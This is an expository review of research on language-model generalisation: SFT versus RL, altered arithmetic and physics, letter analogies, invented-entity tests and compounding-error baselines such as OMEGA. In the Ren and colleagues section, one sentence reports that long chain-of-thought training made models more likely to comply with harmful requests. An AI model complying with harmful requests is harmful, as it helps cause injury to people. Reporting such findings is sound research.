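By April 2026, researchers had moved on to asking what SFT needs in order to generalise. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 20,480 maths problems with long, verified chains of thought and tested them on coding, science and other subjects. This tests transfer between subjects rather than whether a model follows a changed rule, so it is more relevant to the slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises" than to the card game.

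After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved greatly at maths but had improved little or got worse at other things, as earlier studies had found. With eight passes, accuracy in several other subjects fell at first, then rose above its starting level. The number of passes mattered even when the number of training steps stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 44.1% before this training. One pass through all the problems raised its score to 46.8%, while eight passes through an eighth of them raised it to 59.9%.

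The quality of the solutions also mattered. For the same maths questions, training on short human-written solutions, some with missing steps, lowered the model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Short verified solutions raised it slightly, to 40.3%, and long chains of thought raised it to 55.1%. Even chains of thought from Countdown, an arithmetic game very like GeneralPoints, raised it to 43.8%. Ren and colleagues think the model transfers the habit of trying something, checking it and backtracking. Smaller models gained less from the same data. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every benchmark, although it kept writing long answers.

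Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with RL on the same questions, for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results elsewhere were mixed. The researchers don't claim that SFT is better in general, since the two methods used different amounts of computing power and RL depends heavily on how the developer sets the reward. Long chains of thought also made the models considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests.

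Longer training had opposite effects in the two SFT studies. In the card game and Sokoban, longer training on fixed prompts destroyed an ability the model had at the start, whereas with long chains of thought, longer training restored abilities that had dipped. A tester who scores only one saved version of a model could draw the wrong conclusion in either case, and scoring several takes little extra work.

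### Altered arithmetic

In the card game, the prompt always states the new rule. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models can work out a new rule from examples. It takes simple calculations from the GSM8K solutions and alters the arithmetic in nine ways. For instance, a plus sign might mean multiplication, or every result might be 5 too high, negative or written in base 8. Some prompts explain the rule, and others give only worked examples, up to 512 of them.

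Most models did better with a one-sentence explanation of the rule than with hundreds of examples. Qwen2.5-72B got 81.7% right when told the rule without any examples, and 51.3% when it saw 512 examples without the rule. GPT-4o-mini got 71.4% and 47.3%. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, was the exception, with 83.7% for the rule and 87.7% for the examples.

Comparing scores with and without an explanation, rule by rule, helps show whether the model failed to infer a rule or to apply it. When the first number in each calculation became a trigonometric value, Qwen2.5-72B scored 99.6% with an explanation and 30.7% without one, so it could apply the rule but usually failed to infer it. When results had to be converted to another base, the model scored only 43.6% even when the prompt named the base, so its failure to infer that rule is weak evidence about its ability to infer rules.

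To test whether the familiar meanings of arithmetic signs contributed to the errors, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the signs with capital letters. If "5 A 4" means 5 × 4, the model has to learn a new symbol but doesn't have to suppress an old meaning. With eight examples, Qwen2.5-72B got 96.4% of these problems right, compared with about 29% when familiar signs had swapped meanings. This control is useful for any changed-rule test because the model still has to learn a rule, but the rule doesn't conflict with what it learned before.

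Their other checks dealt with flaws that many such tests share:

- About 20% of the questions had the same answer under the old and new rules. Swapping plus and times leaves 2 + 2 = 4 unchanged, for example. Without these questions, no model scored above 0.4% when it had neither examples nor an explanation.
- One example may fit several rules. When O'Brien and colleagues also accepted other rules that fitted all the examples, GPT-5's score with a single example rose by as much as 59 points. From 16 examples onwards the difference almost disappeared.
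- A model might dismiss strange examples as mistakes. But when each example followed a different rule, Qwen2.5-14B fell back on ordinary arithmetic 44.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% when 64 examples agreed. It evidently took consistent examples seriously.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to infer rules from sets of eight examples. Training on all nine rules helped much more on the training items than on new items, and accuracy on new items with two digits swapped fell by 21.4 points. Training on one rule made the model worse at the other eight. After training on eight rules, the model improved substantially on the ninth only if that rule made every result negative, in which case it gained 31.3 points.

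They conclude that the model had memorised superficial patterns. That may be right, but they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with the Instruct version, which Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions. Some of the losses may therefore come from the lack of instruction training. Scores for the base model before fine-tuning would show whether they do. The small gains on held-out rules are still disappointing, but they don't contradict the success of varied prompts in Sokoban, where the model only had to read the new rule.

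### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Base conversion shows how a difficult operation can look like a failure to understand a rule. Researchers had already argued about a similar case in 2023 and 2024. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on a range of analogy problems. Some used strings of letters. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m.

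Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen many such problems in training. They gave it an alphabet in random order, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and in some problems the changed letter moved two places instead of one. For example, if x y l k becomes x y l b, then t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students still did well. Hodel and West took this as a sign that GPT-3's earlier success came from its training data.

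Hodel and West checked whether GPT-3 could cope with the new format. In one check, the prompt introduced the ordinary alphabet as a "fictional" one. In another, they shuffled the alphabet but used no changes that skipped a letter. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy in every case but one. It also did well on the two problem types that only require removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters given. Hodel and West concluded that it could process a shuffled alphabet.

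Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also require counting, which is an auxiliary demand. To find the letter two places after r, the model has to locate r in an unfamiliar list and move along it precisely, which language models of the time did badly. They gave the same kinds of problem to GPT-4. It did significantly worse than people when it couldn't run code, but its accuracy was not significantly different from theirs when it could. It used the code only to look up the letters' positions.

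Hodel and West's checks don't rule out this explanation. Keeping 30% of the original accuracy is a low standard, and a model that often miscounts could meet it. The two types of problem that GPT-3 still solved are the two that don't require it to find a new letter in the alphabet. The students' results don't help much either, because counting along a printed list is easy for people but could still cause a model to fail.

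The reply doesn't isolate the effect of code, though. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, but they let GPT-4 with code reason at length first and asked it again whenever it declined to answer, so part of its improvement may come from the chain of thought. The test with code also used only 120 problems, too few to establish that GPT-4 and people were equally good. GPT-4's success with code does show that it could find the relation in many of these problems, which is hard to explain by recall of problems it had seen, but that success doesn't show what GPT-3 was doing.

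A more direct check would have been to ask each model which letter comes two places after r in the shuffled alphabet, with no analogy involved. If a model can't answer, its failed analogies are weak evidence about its reasoning. Hodel and West would have a much stronger case if it answered correctly and still failed the analogies.

### Changed parameters and changed laws

Evaluators can change physics to different degrees. Setting g to 3.7 changes a constant but no formulas. Making gravity weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2 changes an exponent but keeps the law's familiar form. Replacing F = ma with F = mv makes force proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so most of what a model knows about motion becomes misleading. Recent physics tests cover the last two cases and usually require the model to discover the law as well as apply it. These tests use general models,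 so the old rule comes from pretraining.

NewtonBench belongs mostly to the middle case. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics that change the parameters of known laws but keep their general form. The model chooses experiments, receives the results and submits an equation. *DiscoverPhysics* also reports that the leading models tested in the NewtonBench paper solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks.

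*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports newer scores for three lighter models. The team ran each model in a simple loop of reasoning and experiments, and again with EpiCompass. This software makes the model record its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, choose among several candidates whenever it proposes a new hypothesis, and recheck its answer before submitting it. The last two columns give results with EpiCompass on the easiest and hardest tasks.

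| Model | Simple loop | EpiCompass | Easy equation alone | Hard equation in a complex system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 94.4% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 92.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 90.7% | 17.6% |

Even with the simple loop, Muse-Glimmer-30B solved about 47% of the tasks set in complex systems, so the earlier figure of 30% is out of date. All three models nearly always found an easy altered equation when it was presented in isolation. A more careful procedure than the simple loop added 6 to 15 points without changing the models, so the benchmark measures how well a model investigates as well as how flexible it is about physics. With the simple loop, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made claims that its own data didn't support in about a quarter of its attempts. In roughly another 16%, it recognised evidence against a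 hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway.

Wiemann and colleagues went further and changed the laws themselves. Their 22 simulated worlds include invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that periodically reverse. To pass, a model has to predict how new particles will move and explain the law well enough to satisfy a rubric applied by another language model. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts, compared with 21.7% and 36.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations were slightly worse on average, and it tended to settle on a type of law early and then adjust its numbers. The strongest models failed most consistently in worlds with something hidden.

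In November tests by Yu and colleagues, Gemini-3.7-Flash passed 15.2% of worlds on a single attempt with EpiCompass, compared with 6.1% with the simple loop. Their scores are all consistent with a set of 11 worlds, the number Wiemann and colleagues released publicly, so they may not be comparable with the scores on all 22 worlds.

### Finding a law and using it

A model that fails in a world with altered physics may not have inferred the new law, or may have inferred it but calculated with the old one. Zhang (2026) tried to separate these two failures in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of a world, such as a block that moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it. They then had to infer the rules, restate them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations.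 Each model had five trials in each world.

In the world where F = mv, 6 of the 15 trials passed. Gemini reintroduced F = ma in four of its five trials. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its trials but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Counting physics alone, 9 of the 15 trials passed. In a world that follows Aristotle's physics, where heavier things fall faster, 6 of 15 trials passed. The marking there was strict about vocabulary as well as content. One recorded error was that Claude mentioned the standard answer about a falling feather, though only to say that it would not use it.

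The third world's only rule is that every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. No trial passed. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The models most often treated energy as the decaying quantity and worked out the others from it. Under the rule, the swing of a weight on a spring should shrink from 10 cm to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If its energy shrank by 1% per second instead, the swing would still be about 6 cm, because it is proportional to the square root of the energy.

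Zhang interprets this as a gap between qualitative and quantitative reasoning. That may be right, but each model based its predictions on the rules it had inferred, and in this world the models failed to infer the rules correctly in 8 of the 15 trials. Some of the 23 errors could therefore come from correctly applying incorrect rules. An extra run that gives the model the correct law would distinguish these errors from mistakes in applying the rules, as explaining the rules does in altered arithmetic.

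A model can also make the mistake of recognising the familiar law and looking no further. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 118 problems in current research. In the "real" setting, models look for a formula that fits published data. In the "parallel" setting, models query a simulator to find a hidden law, which is a published formula with a new element, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance. The two settings use different scoring, so the difference between a model's scores does not measure how much the altered law hurt its performance.

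The parallel scores include half marks for the published formula without the new element, so a model that recited that formula every time would score 50%. GPT-6 scored 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 58.7% and GPT-5.5 58.3%, while the other 11 models scored between 33% and 52%. The share of problems in which a model found the complete altered law is more informative. It was 42% for GPT-6 and averaged about 12% across all 14 models.

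Huang and colleagues also checked which published formulas the models could write from memory, given only the variable names. The models recovered the published part of the hidden law 92% of the time for formulas that all of them could write from memory, and 61% of the time for formulas that none could. But they found the complete law about equally often in both groups. On the problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the textbook formula and none found the added part.

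## Unfamiliar and invented entities

Models memorise facts about particular people, places and things as well as learning general rules, so a test about famous films may measure memory instead of reasoning. To address this, an evaluator can replace the known names in an existing test and see whether accuracy falls, or teach the model facts about invented things and see whether it can use them. Renaming a film removes everything the model knew about it. GSM-Symbolic changed both the names and the numbers in grade-school maths problems, but the new names removed very little, because solving the problems requires no knowledge of the people in them.

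### Renaming hospitals and films

In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) tested how well eight language models repair errors in public tables of hospitals, films and beers. In the hospital table, nearly every error replaces a character with an x, so "Birmingham" might become "Birminghxm". Each of the 20 rows in a prompt described a different hospital, so the models could not copy the right value from another row about the same hospital.

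The hospital table came in four versions: the original, fresh real records from a newer edition of the hospital registry, invented names made of English words, and invented names made of random syllables. In both invented versions, phone numbers and other identifiers became random digits, and the errors stayed in the same positions. The table below gives the four commercial models' F1 scores on names, addresses and identifying numbers. F1 combines the share of errors that a model repaired with the share of its edits that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

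| Model | Original | Fresh real records | English-word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The drop from the original names to the English-word names measures how much a model loses when the hospital is unfamiliar. The spelling is still familiar, so "Maplx" is easy to correct to "Maple". The further drop to syllable names measures the effect of unfamiliar spelling, because "Vxlmora" is hard to correct without having seen "Velmora". For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two drops are 0.38 and 0.34.

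All four models did slightly better on the fresh records than on the benchmark's rows, which counts against another explanation, that they had memorised those rows. But 33 of the 34 hospitals in the fresh table were also in the original, so these scores are no evidence of how the models perform on unfamiliar hospitals.

Part of the first drop was unavoidable, because 97 of the 219 errors in these columns are in numbers. A model may have memorized a real hospital's phone number, but no model can work out a missing digit in a random one. A cleaner that fixed every other error and left the numbers alone would score about 0.72 on the renamed tables, so GPT-6.1-Sol's 0.71 with English-word names is close to the best possible result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 104 errors, compared with GPT-6.1-Sol's 120, but scored only 0.50 because nearly half of its edits were wrong. Many of the wrong edits were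 probably guesses at missing digits.

Yang and colleagues built the syllable names from only 24 syllables, all of which appear in every prompt. This was a flaw, because a careful reader could restore 95 of the damaged names by elimination. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of these and the other three commercial models each restored between 8 and 12, which explains most of GPT-6.1-Sol's lead in the last column. Adding 20 corrected example rows and the position of every error to the prompt also helped, and it almost removed the effect of odd spelling. With this information, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.76 with English-word names and 0.75 with syllable names.

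### Missing answers and unused clues

Renaming the films in the film table makes one kind of error impossible to repair, though another kind remains repairable. In 190 rows, a Rotten Tomatoes label such as "american_ultra" appears where the film's IMDb number, "tt3316948", should be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced 78 of these labels with the right number when the films were real and none when they were invented. Nothing connects an invented title to a random number, so any model would have scored zero on the invented films.

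The same rows give the release year as a range, such as "2014 2015 2016", and the middle year is correct in 167 of them. Renaming leaves these ranges unchanged, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on years fell from 91% to 18% because it mostly chose the first year. The prompt still contained the right answer but did not specify which year to choose, and with real films the model could use its memory to decide. To test reasoning alone, the evaluator would have to state the rule or give examples of it.

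In the beer table, every error is a formatting error, such as a state stuck to the end of a city's name, and the damaged cell contains everything needed to repair it. Renaming did not significantly lower the scores of seven of the eight models on this table. This control suggests that invented names alone do little harm when the answer is still available.

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping famous names and changing the facts. For example, they listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken* and treated the table as correct. With an ordinary cleaning prompt, the four commercial models replaced the listed director with the real one in 68% to 100% of such entries. With instructions to trust the table over prior knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol changed none of 57 entries, but Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23. No model put in the real director when the film had a syllable name, so the famous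 title must have prompted the mistake.

### Renaming tests of fine-tuned models

An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (Meng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar weakness in models fine-tuned for the single task of listing the relations between things mentioned in a document, such as which record label released a song. The researchers replaced the names with other real ones from Wikidata. Each replacement had the same specific type, so a boy band was replaced by another boy band, not just any organisation. If a document used both "Sony Music" and "Sony", the replacement also needed two names, such as "Matador Records" and "Matador". Without this matching, the new documents might have been wrong or harder to follow for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

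Renaming the entities in the test documents lowered the best model's F1 score from 79.3% to 57.0%. The models mostly missed relations instead of inventing them. In one typical case, recall fell from 65.5% to 37.3%, while precision only fell from 84.6% to 81.5%. One reason may be that about 27% of the names in the original documents also appeared in the fine-tuning data, compared with 7% after renaming. With the original names, the models could also have used facts from pretraining.

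Some of the missed relations may not have been errors. If a document mentions a city and a country without connecting them, a model can supply the connection from memory only if the pair is real. After renaming, the document gives no basis for that relation. The larger losses on relations between names in different sentences fit this explanation, though a general difficulty with long documents would produce them too. Meng and colleagues improved the models' robustness by adding renamed documents to the training data.

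Renaming can also show that a fine-tuned model does not have a suspected failure. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recognise mock politeness, such as a compliment that is really an insult. All the training and test material came from one Chinese television drama, *Empresses in the Palace*, so the model might simply have learned which characters tend to be insincere.

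Kang and colleagues replaced the characters' names throughout 525 multiple-choice questions, using two sets of new names. They kept ranks, relationships and dialogue the same, removed 17 questions that depended on a name or had unresolved problems, and froze the remaining 508 before testing.

| Model | Original names | New names (average of two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model before training | 36.2% | 32.5% |
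| 8B model after training | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9% | 58.2% |

The trained model was probably not relying on the names, because its accuracy did not fall. Qwen3.8-Max lost almost 10 points, and the small trained model overtook it. The plot and dialogue were unchanged, though, so a model that knew the drama well could still have recognised a scene.

### Teaching a model about invented events

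An evaluator can also teach a model invented facts, rather than remove its knowledge by replacing names. The evaluator then knows where the model learned the facts and can check what it does with them. For *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o made up 100 events and wrote about each in the style of news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blogs. It also wrote questions about them, such as who was behind a line of AI-driven ice cream carts. GPT-4o then tried to answer every question twice, with and without the relevant document. The multiple-choice tests used only questions that it could not answer without the document.

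Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the documents, mixed with ordinary web text, but not on the questions. In one experiment they left out every document about a third of the events. If a model learns facts, it should improve on questions about the events it read about and stay the same on the others. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both:

| Questions about | Before training | After training |
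|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The gains were 13.4 and 12.9 points. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the invented documents must have caused it. But the model could not have learned the answers about events it never read about, so it had probably learned what GPT-4o's invented names and phrases tend to look like, which helps in picking the right option. The data don't rule out some learning of facts, because with this many questions the half-point difference between the gains has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

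The answer options made the problem worse. A program had assembled the wrong options from answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" appeared in almost a third of the lists, even for questions that began with "who". The model had first chosen "Western and Eastern" for about a quarter of the questions it newly got right. Wrong options of the same type as the right answer, such as other invented people, would have made this a better test.

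The form of the training text also affects the result. The model improved least when it trained on bare lists of the invented facts, although it memorised those lists almost perfectly. However, there were far fewer lists than documents, so the model saw each list many more times. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) compared formats in about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective formats for teaching facts, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the least effective. A model that fails a test on invented articles might therefore have passed if it had learned the same facts from questions and answers. In the same experiments, numbers were harder to teach than categories.

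### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Models recall a taught fact more easily than they use it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, using real but obscure facts from databases of biomedicine and academic research. To check that the facts were new to the models, they tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions about such facts before training. The models answered only 3.8–6.0% correctly.

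After fine-tuning on 1,000 facts at a time, the models could recall at least 97% of them. Two kinds of new question then tested whether they could use the facts:

- A chaining question needs one fact to reach the next. The model learns that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The question is which drug targets the proteins that embryos express.
- An intersection question asks what two things have in common. The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and also carries propiolactone. The question is which protein carries both.

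On the biomedical facts, the models got 77–87% of the intersection questions right but only 8–18% of the chaining questions. Intersection is easier partly because the model has already memorised the answer for each drug separately, so it may not need to compare anything. The chaining scores may be a little too low, since embryos express many proteins and the answer key might be missing a true answer. Two-step questions about invented people avoid this problem because the evaluator wrote every fact about them.

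A language model processes text in a series of layers. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores a new fact in early or late layers, where the model can recall it directly, but that the model combines facts in the middle layers. To test this, they copied the model's internal representation of an entity's name from one layer to another while the model was answering. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on chaining questions rose from 11.4% to 54.2%. Copying the representation of an unrelated entity raised it only to 18.4%.

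That comparison makes the hypothesis look stronger than it is. A question counted as solved if copying between any of the model's 1,296 pairs of layers produced the right answer, but the test with the unrelated entity allowed only 36 attempts, one per layer. Dai and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. Simply asking Qwen2.5-3B to write out two reasoning steps raised its score to 28.8%.

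Their training experiment is better evidence, because it didn't involve choosing the best of many attempts. They added a second term to the fine-tuning loss:

L = L(answer) + λ × ‖h(middle) − h(late)‖² / ‖h(late)‖²

Here h is the representation of the entity's name in a middle or late layer, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Training now pulls the middle layer's representation towards the late one. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on chaining questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7%, and the larger of two Llama models improved from 13.2% to 15.7%. Applying the same term to the words just before the name did not help. This supports the view that location matters, but location can't be the whole explanation, because the models still got more than 80% of the questions wrong.

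Some memorised facts become usable with very little extra training. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught a small Qwen model pairs of invented names, such as a person and their mother, joined by a meaningless symbol. After 20 passes through the data, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the pairs. One more pass over half of the pairs, with a single normal wording for each relation, raised this to 76%. The model could then answer questions about pairs left out of that pass, as well as questions with new wordings and in four other languages.

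As a control, Wu and colleagues asked the model about unrelated things, and it was no more likely than before to produce the memorised name. It had evidently connected the symbol with the relation and not just learned to say the second name after the first. These were mostly questions about single facts, so the result doesn't contradict the poor chaining scores. But it means a low score straight after training is weak evidence that a model failed to store the facts.

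### Checking the names

An invented name may already belong to something real. Searching the web, and the pretraining data if they are public, will catch many accidental matches. Partial matches matter too. Yang and colleagues found that the small words, numbers and punctuation in a film's title can be enough to identify it, so they generated these separately for their invented titles.

The evaluator should then test the model on the questions before fine-tuning it. If it does better than guessing, either it already knows something about the supposedly new material or the questions give away their answers. In *FictionalQA*, Llama-3.1-8B started at about 31% on questions with four options, probably because the wrong options were poor.

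Invented names also often take more tokens than famous ones, because the tokenizer may have a single token for a common word. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured this for Bielik, a family of Polish language models that uses two tokenizers. The study had 42 famous and 42 invented names of each type, roughly matched for length. The table shows how well token count alone separates the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

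| Type of name | Smaller models' tokenizer | Larger models' tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Cities | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Writers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Musicians | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Name length didn't distinguish real from invented writers and musicians, but it did for some of the athletes. It also did for some cities in one tokenizer, where several large cities take a single token and no invented place name can be that short. Name lengths therefore have to be matched in tokens, using the tokenizer of the model under test, because matching letter counts isn't enough.

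An invented name can look unnatural even when it is as long as a real one. Brzezinka added a third group of real but obscure names and measured how widely activity spread among each model's internal units as it read each question. For athletes, this measure separated famous names from obscure real ones almost perfectly (0.97–1.00), so it reflected more than the strangeness of invented names. But it also separated obscure real names from invented ones (0.70–0.82). The models may have learned a little about some of the obscure athletes, or the invented names may still have looked odd. An evaluator who includes obscure real names can check whether accuracy falls for them too.

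The answer must still follow from the prompt or the training documents. One way to check is to give a person only that material and ask them to answer. If the answer is an arbitrary identifier, Yang and colleagues recommend supplying a list of candidates or a source that the model can search.

Fine-tuning on invented facts can also make a model more likely to treat unrelated invented names as real. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about made-up companies and other invented things, then asked them whether various names were real. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After training, this rose to 53%, although the documents had nothing to do with the company. A model may therefore accept a taught name as real only because it now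 accepts most names. To check for this, the evaluator should also ask about invented names that were not in the training documents.

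## Harder instances than those in training

An evaluator can also test a model on bigger versions of familiar problems, with longer numbers, more steps or more things to keep track of. A model that has learned a general method should be able to use it on these problems, but it will make more mistakes because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. For instance, adding a fifth card to the card game lowered accuracy even for the models that did well with new rules. Before treating such a drop as a failure to generalise, the evaluator needs to know how far accuracy would have fallen even if the model had learned a general method.

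### How much decline to expect

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Its accuracy on problems with n steps is then

A(n) = pⁿ

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it solves about 90% of ten-step problems and 37% of hundred-step problems. This decline doesn't show a failure to generalise, because the model is just as accurate at the hundredth step as at the first.

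The same applies to number size. Long multiplication of two d-digit numbers takes d² single-digit products, or 9 for three-digit numbers and 36 for six-digit numbers. A model with 99% accuracy on each product would get 91% of the three-digit problems right and 70% of the six-digit ones, even if it added up the products without error.

To look for a real failure, the developer can estimate p from problems inside the training range and extend the curve beyond it. Suppose two models trained on problems with up to ten steps:

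| Steps | Expected if p = 0.99 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 12 | 89% | 88% | 55% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% | 12% |

Model A stays close to the curve, but Model B departs from it just past its training range, where each of the two extra steps succeeds only about 78% of the time. The departure is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where the curve becomes the straight line log A(n) = n log p and Model B's results bend away from it.

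A bend could also appear because each step gets harder in a longer problem, where the model has more intermediate results to keep track of, or because the answer runs into a length limit. The best control is to train a second copy of the model on problems with up to 20 steps. If the bend moves to 20, the training range caused it, and if it stays at ten, the cause is something about problems of that size.

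The formula can also predict too steep a fall in accuracy. A model that checks its work will correct some errors, and accuracy on a test set that mixes very easy problems with hard ones will level off as the model fails the hard ones. If the model writes out its steps, the position of its first mistake is another check. With a constant error rate, the chance of a mistake at step 20 doesn't depend on whether the problem has 30 steps or 300. If the first mistakes come earlier in longer problems, the model is doing worse on the individual steps.

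### OMEGA

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a training cutoff to a wide range of mathematics. Its 40 problem templates cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each template has a complexity measure δ, a whole number that rises with difficulty, such as the size of a matrix or the number of corners of a polygon. Problems with δ at or below a cutoff δ₀ are used for training, and those above it form the out-of-distribution test. An in-distribution test set comes from the same range as the training problems. Sun and colleagues chose the cutoff so that the untuned model solved fewer than half of the training problems, leaving room for improvement. A program generates every problem and computes its answer, for example by listing all the cases.

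The benchmark tests three kinds of generalisation, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity:

- Exploratory: the model applies a known method to a harder problem. It trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon, then has to count them inside a twelve-sided polygon.
- Compositional: the model combines two skills that it practised separately.
- Transformative: the test problem looks familiar, but the practised method fails or becomes hopelessly slow, so the model needs a different one.

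For each kind, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In this form of RL, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average.

For the exploratory tests, the model was trained on levels 1 and 2. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who has what, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points at higher ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 points at the trained levels and 8 at higher ones. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at level 3 rose only from 6% to 10%. At level 5 it stayed at 3%, even when training included levels 1 to 4.

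Sun and colleagues conclude that gains from easy problems carry over to somewhat harder ones and then level off. The Zebra result is strong evidence of carry-over. The smaller gains are harder to interpret because they have no per-step baseline. If training raised per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.97, accuracy on whole problems would rise by 27 percentage points for five-step problems, 42 for 20-step problems and 16 for 60-step problems, even though the per-step improvement was the same in each case.

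A higher level doesn't always mean more steps, either. The GCD template measures complexity by the number of digits in the answer. Euclid's method, the standard way to find a GCD, repeatedly divides one number by another and keeps the remainder. Multiplying both starting numbers by 1,000 makes the answer three digits longer but leaves the number of divisions the same. The GCD results may therefore measure arithmetic with long numbers more than longer reasoning.

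Sun and colleagues also tested four stronger models without fine-tuning, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Accuracy started near 100% at the lowest levels and fell towards zero at the highest. Accumulated slips can't fully explain this fall, because DeepSeek-R1 also skipped steps, which the formula pⁿ doesn't account for. In its wrong answers about the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows), calculation took up about 65% of the reasoning at level 1 and less than 40% at level 7. Guesses about the answer replaced it, while the remaining calculations became more accurate.

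### OMEGA's combined skills and new methods

In the compositional tests, RL greatly improved many of the separate skills. Accuracy on a problem about rotating polygons, for example, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But accuracy on most combinations of skills rose by about 6 points or less. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and those gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the two skills in training with a neighbouring one.

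They interpret this as a failure to combine skills that the model had mastered, but it hadn't mastered pattern matching. Its accuracy on that skill rose only from 6% to 22%, so combinations that depend on it will rarely succeed.

Some combinations also need more than the two practised skills. One pair trains the model to find the GCD of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial, then asks for the GCD of two polynomials. RL brought no improvement here. The example that Sun and colleagues give is

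x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found every real root of both polynomials would find none in common and would probably answer that they share no factor. To succeed, it has to either factorise without relying on real roots or extend Euclid's method to polynomials, and the training problems require neither.

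One transformative test, which calls for a change of method, involves counting words. The training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can solve case by case. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Working through the cases for a general n is messy. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

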